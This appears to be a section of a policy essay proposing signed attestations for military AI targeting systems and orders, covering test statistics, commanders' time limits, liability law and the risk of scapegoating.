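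The repeated process is less dependable than it looks, because soldiers find new uses for their software. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators later adapted it for targeting. Tests of its video analysis would be weak evidence of how well it helps to choose targets.

Materiality is harder to apply to military orders. The law of war tolerates some harm, since it permits an attack that is expected to kill civilians if their deaths are not excessive in relation to the military gain. But that rule covers attacks aimed at military targets and makes no allowance for hitting a school by mistake. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin that comes close to setting a numerical threshold. The bill would let the defence secretary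 waive a ban on certain autonomous attacks only if, among other things, the weapon's error rate was no higher than a human operator's.

### Harm that nobody can restate

A company can restate its accounts, and investors who lost money can sometimes recover part of it. Payments after a military strike can compensate families but can't reverse the deaths. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building.

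A corporate certificate describes a quarter that has already ended, so exposing a false certificate a year later still does some good. An official who orders an attack needs evidence before it happens, because punishing her afterwards can only deter others from later attacks. Military certification would therefore have to be able to stop an order, which corporate certification rarely needs to do.

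### Secrecy and an enemy who adapts

Outsiders could seldom check a military certificate against what later happened, and even Congress may know little about how the military uses AI. During the Iran war, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee that oversees the Pentagon, was asked whether a person always approves strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Brennan Center notes that commercial secrecy also makes it difficult for the armed forces themselves to inspect suppliers' targeting algorithms for biases that lead the software to mistake civilians for military targets.

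Some of this secrecy is necessary, because the enemy could read a public certificate. If the enemy learned that the commander's drones had never been tested in snow, it would move its launchers when it snowed. Companies face a milder version of this problem. HealthSouth's accountants, for example, kept false entries below the auditors' threshold for review.

The government could publish its testing methods and keep the results secret. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, would require public standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons. Outsiders could then judge whether the tests were demanding, but would still have to rely on officials with security clearances to say whether a weapon had passed.

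### Ninety seconds

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives an AI-generated target at 2:47 a.m. An allied country supplied the model, and allied analysts the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser.

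A chief executive who received her quarterly report 90 seconds before the deadline could read perhaps a page of it. She would lack what the Ninth Circuit called a "sufficient basis" for certifying the rest. The commander's case differs in one respect, because waiting may let a missile launcher fire. That urgency gives the commander a reason to act without checking the facts, but if she then certifies that she checked them, her statement is still false.

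Many targets, such as bridges, headquarters and naval bases, allow more time because they don't move, and staff can study them for months. Any rush to attack them usually comes from someone's decision about how many to attack in a day.

### A draft certificate

A military certificate would need two parts, because the people who know how a weapon performed in tests are rarely those who know why a commander wants to use it. The system attestation would come before the weapon enters service, and someone would renew it after any important change:

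| Clause | Text | Who could sign it truthfully | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tested limits | Testers ran version __ in __ independent trials, under the listed conditions, and recorded __ failures. This statement covers no other conditions. | The head of an independent test office | Test records, and a definition of failure written before the tests |
| 2. Known defects | The attached list contains every defect known to the signers that could cause a wrongful attack. | The programme's chief engineer; the manufacturer for its own code | Fault reports, incident records, results of hostile testing |
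| 3. Changes since testing | The attached list contains every change to software, data or use since the tests. This attestation lapses on __ or at the next change not on the list. | The official who controls which version the forces use | Version log, and a comparison of the installed software with the tested version |

The order attestation would cover one order or a defined group of attacks:

| Clause | Text | Who could sign it truthfully | Evidence |
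|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Purpose | The system is to attack __ in order to __, inside this area and between these times. | The commander who gives the order | Her own plan |
| 5. Authority | The signer has authority for this order under __. The order keeps within clause 1. | The same commander, on a military lawyer's advice | Rules of engagement, the current system attestation |
| 6. Facts relied on | The order rests on these facts. The list gives a source, date and method for each. | The intelligence officer for the list; the commander for having relied on it | Dated images, reports, the method used to locate the target |
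| 7. Who checked | These people checked these facts, using these sources. | Each person for his or her own check | Notes of each check |
| 8. Doubts raised | The signer asked everyone named above what counts against the order. They answered as follows. | The commander | Written answers, including "none", and any database warnings |

Kelly's bill is the closest existing model for the first part. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that attacks without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational testing had certified the weapon. The tests would include jamming, false signals and attempts to manipulate the weapon. Testers would have to repeat them after a significant software update or a change in the weapon's surroundings.

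But the director would also have to certify that the weapon allows "ultimate human responsibility", which the bill defines to include a commander's ability to ensure compliance with all applicable law. No test record could support a statement that broad. Clause 1 is narrower, so an honest official could sign it.

The evidence officials would need to certify such orders may not exist yet. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It found no fixed step at which anyone must verify, before development proceeds, that the design makes meaningful human oversight technically possible.

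Clause 2 has the same weakness as the words "based on my knowledge", because an engineer who avoids looking for defects will know of few. Requiring hostile tests partly addresses this weakness. Another part of Kelly's bill would also help by letting operators report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal.

Clause 5 requires the commander to compare her order with the tests, which connects the two attestations. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) quotes Michael Meier, a senior legal adviser to the US Army, who said that a commander must first consider what a weapon was designed to do and what testing has shown it can do reliably. If the tests covered only deserts and the valley is forested, she cannot truthfully sign.

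In clause 6, a confidence score should not count as a fact about the target. If a score of 0.94 means a recommendation has a 94% chance of being right, about six of every 100 such recommendations are wrong. The commander would do better to list what the system detected, when, and what else could explain it.

Clause 7 helps only if the checks draw on different sources. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The requirement would last five years and exempt missile defence. The bill's test is necessary but not enough, because a person who looks up the target in the same database that the AI read would add little.

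Clause 8 is meant to catch omissions like those in the Carter Page applications. It would also have given the intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target a formal way to raise his doubts, at least if the people preparing the order had known of him. A script for legal advisers in The Cove ends with a similar question: what would the commander want to know if there were ten more seconds?

CNN reported that commanders at Minab bypassed warnings that intelligence was badly out of date. Clause 8 would have required them to copy those warnings onto the order. They might have attacked anyway, but they would have known that investigators could later read the warnings.

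### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Clause 1 asks for the number of trials because a perfect record means little without it. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability *p* each time, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small values of *p*, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05. The bound is therefore reached when *np* is 3:

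upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred trials without an error put an upper bound of 3 percent on the error rate. Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to support a statement that the AI makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 attacks. If they see one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same statement.

A weapon at that bound would average five wrongful strikes in 5,000 engagements. According to Just Security, American and Israeli forces attacked 17,000 targets in 40 days in Iran. A weapon with the same error rate would average 17 wrongful strikes in a campaign of that size. Showing that the average would be no higher than one would take 51,000 clean trials.

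Trials also have to be independent, which is easy to forget in simulations. Suppose testers build 30 simulated landscapes and run each one 100 times. If the weapon behaves the same way on every run in a landscape, they have 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10 percent.

The bound applies only while real attacks resemble the trials. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and in snow its score fell to 30 percent. Filler gives the example of an algorithm that learns in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be normal for civilians, so the algorithm can work as designed and still pick out the wrong people.

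After a software update, a cautious tester would restart the count of clean trials from zero. If the supplier updated the software every week, testers would need more than 400 clean trials a day to keep the attestation current.

An enemy can do more damage than either, because it chooses the conditions. Suppose the drones mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a missile launcher, and only one test in 10,000 would include such a lorry. The chance that 3,000 tests include none is 74 percent, so the weapon may well pass. If the enemy discovers the flaw and makes civilian lorries carry pipes, such lorries might appear in one engagement in ten. In 5,000 engagements, the drones would attack 500 of them.

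### Attaching responsibility to a decision the commander makes

A commander with 90 seconds cannot truthfully sign clauses 6 to 8 for each target. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that commanders should not be asked to approve each target. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link to a drone before it strikes, and operators say there are more attacks than they can meaningfully review. Carey thinks that approving a machine's targets in seconds often just makes the machine's judgment look like a human's. He writes that for responsibility to mean anything, "it must attach to an act of judgment the commander actually performs".

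He proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells and classify each by its risk to civilians and friendly troops. Every weapon would carry a certified rating, and the commander would decide how much freedom weapons with each rating have in each cell, and until when. A drone would carry the map and a clock, so even without a radio signal it could switch to a more restrictive mode near a hospital.

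In the example of the valley, the commander might sign a statement at 5 a.m. that her staff had found no civilians there and that the drones may hunt launchers until 11. She has hours to prepare and can make that judgment herself. The order attestation would need few changes. Its facts would concern the valley instead of individual launchers, and clause 7 would name the people who had looked for civilians.

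Miller, a US Army lawyer, reached a similar position based on the existing law on commanders. He would require autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can understand them, limit at least when and where they are used, and investigate when they do something unexpected. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also argues that armed forces assign responsibility through command, and that demands for control over every act are poorly suited to them.

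This seems the best answer to the problem of speed, but it creates another risk because conditions can change after the commander signs. A family fleeing another battle could enter the valley at 9 a.m., four hours after she approved the map. A shorter time limit would reduce that danger but require her to approve many more maps. Carey expects AI to draft the maps in time, and wants people to keep the final decision at a level of detail they can properly review. If commanders approve hundreds of machine-drawn cells in a morning, their signatures will mean as little as signatures on individual targets.

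### What the law can punish now

The certificate would have its clearest legal effect through the military crime of making a false official statement. An officer who signs an official document knowing it is false and intending to deceive faces up to five years in prison. If a commander wrote in clause 7 that an analyst had checked the target when nobody had, prosecutors would not need to prove the strike was unlawful. Civilian officials face the same maximum under the general law against lying to the government. Like Section 906, neither crime covers an honest mistake.

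Dereliction of duty covers more conduct, because negligence is enough to convict. The maximum sentence for negligent dereliction is only three months, or 18 months if it causes death or serious injury. Prosecutors have to show that the officer had a duty and knew, or should have known, about it. A vague duty to take care is hard to prove in court, but a signed promise to ask for doubts would make the duty definite. However, civilians such as the defence secretary are not ordinarily subject to military law.

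Command responsibility is the main doctrine for senior leaders, and it applies at every level, including to the civilians who head the armed forces. Miller explains that commanders can be criminally liable for their forces' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. They must also seek reasonably available information, and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. Judge Leon similarly refused to let Brian Hutchison of RTI Surgical defend himself by pointing to advisers who lacked the facts.

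Command responsibility, however, requires that somebody below the commander has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly trusted it probably has not either. Miller replies that a commander can still be held to account for failing to train her forces or to investigate what went wrong. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, also thinks existing doctrines are sufficient, provided that commanders have predictable systems, proper training and discipline. She relies partly on state responsibility, under which the country answers for the wrong. That may secure compensation, but it gives the person who signs no personal reason to be careful.

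A President who signed an order attestation would risk almost nothing in court. In 1982 the Supreme Court gave Presidents absolute immunity from damages for their official acts. In 2024 it held that Presidents also cannot be prosecuted for using their core constitutional powers, and are at least presumed immune from prosecution for other official acts. This immunity does not cover the officers who carry out the order, but the President can pardon them.

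Victims' families have little chance of suing successfully. A 1988 law generally makes the government the defendant in place of an employee sued for acts on the job, and the government has kept its immunity from suits over wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries. Courts are also reluctant to judge military decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, because it saw the decision to attack as a political question. Officials who approve strikes face nothing comparable to the shareholders' suits that put pressure on executives even when the SEC does nothing.

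### Recklessness or loss of office

Congress could narrow the gap by making it an offence to sign an attestation recklessly. The standard would cover a commander who saw a specific warning that the target might be a school and signed without asking about it, but not one whose staff had given her a careful answer that turned out to be wrong. A court would have to consider how much time she had, because spending an hour checking may be reasonable when the target is a bridge and impossible when it is a launcher about to fire.

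The main objection is that fear of prosecution could make officers hesitate when delay would lead to deaths. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it would have spared civilians. A recklessness rule is less likely to cause such hesitation than a negligence rule, because it would not punish officers who were merely careless. But it would probably encourage defensive paperwork, as a similar rule might among executives.

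Congress would need to put the rule in a statute. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a warning that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress. Kelly's bill would at least put certification into law, but it sets no penalty for a false certificate.

Loss of office is a milder sanction and needs no criminal trial. Filler describes a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently collides with another ship. The navy relieves her of command because a captain answers for how the crew works when she is absent. Section 304, on executives' bonuses, works similarly.

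A rule that removed a commander after any wrongful strike would punish bad luck. If a weapon errs once in 1,000 attacks, a commander who uses it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike, however careful she is. The rule would also give her a strong reason not to look for mistakes.

A better trigger would be a false clause in the attestation or an error rate well above the attested one. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 attacks has only about a 1 in 180 chance of making 12 or more mistakes in 5,000 attacks. Twelve mistakes would therefore be good evidence that the attestation was no longer accurate. Its signers would then have to show that they had renewed it properly or leave their posts. Someone independent would have to count the mistakes, since the signers' careers would depend on the total. This sanction could not apply to a President, whom only Congress or the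 voters can remove.

### Would the certificate create scapegoats?

Supporters of certification can point out that, like sub-certification, it forces people to put bad news in writing, and that it names an accountable person. Blycha and colleagues report that Australia's defence policy already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI-enabled function and bars anyone from transferring accountability to a technology. In the United States, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff would designate an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security.

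The power to refuse to sign may matter more than the signature. Under Kelly's bill, the Pentagon could not field the weapon if the director of testing refused to sign. A subordinate who is told to sign clause 7 without having checked anything can answer that signing would be a crime, which is a stronger objection than saying the order seems rushed.

Opponents reply that the person who signs may have little power over the result. Filler describes the fear that human commanders will become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", who take the blame for systems they cannot control. He also warns that senior leaders may deny responsibility by saying they had too little knowledge or control, which would leave their subordinates accountable. After the Belgrade bombing, the government punished only CIA employees who had no authority to approve the strike. An order attestation signed by a captain on the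 night shift would make that outcome easier to repeat.

Sarbanes-Oxley avoided this by requiring signatures from the two officers who control the company's budget and staff. The military equivalent would require the official who sets the pace of a campaign to sign for that pace. If a general decides to attack 1,000 targets in a day, he should state how many people are checking them and how long they have for each. The captain would still sign for her own order, but investigators could see who had given her only 90 seconds to check it.

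Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If officials had signed the five clauses of the order attestation for each of the 17,000 targets in Iran, they would have made 85,000 statements in 40 days, or more than 2,000 a day. Staff would soon have copied answers from one form to the next. Signing for an area or a group of similar targets would reduce the number, but each group would have to be narrow enough that some facts were still true of every target in it.

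The certificate could also make signing orders without reading them seem acceptable. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, according to CNN. A signature under every order would seem to confirm his account even if nobody had time to read what they signed. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to guarantee operators enough time and information for genuine judgment, which a signature cannot provide.

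The form could reduce this danger by letting signers admit what they have not done. A commander with no time for an independent check would write "not checked" in clause 7 and decide whether to attack anyway. She could be right to attack, since the launcher might kill people if left alone. Her signature would then record the decision she actually made, to attack without a check. Her superiors could limit how often anyone may attack without a check, and forbid it for targets near schools and hospitals.
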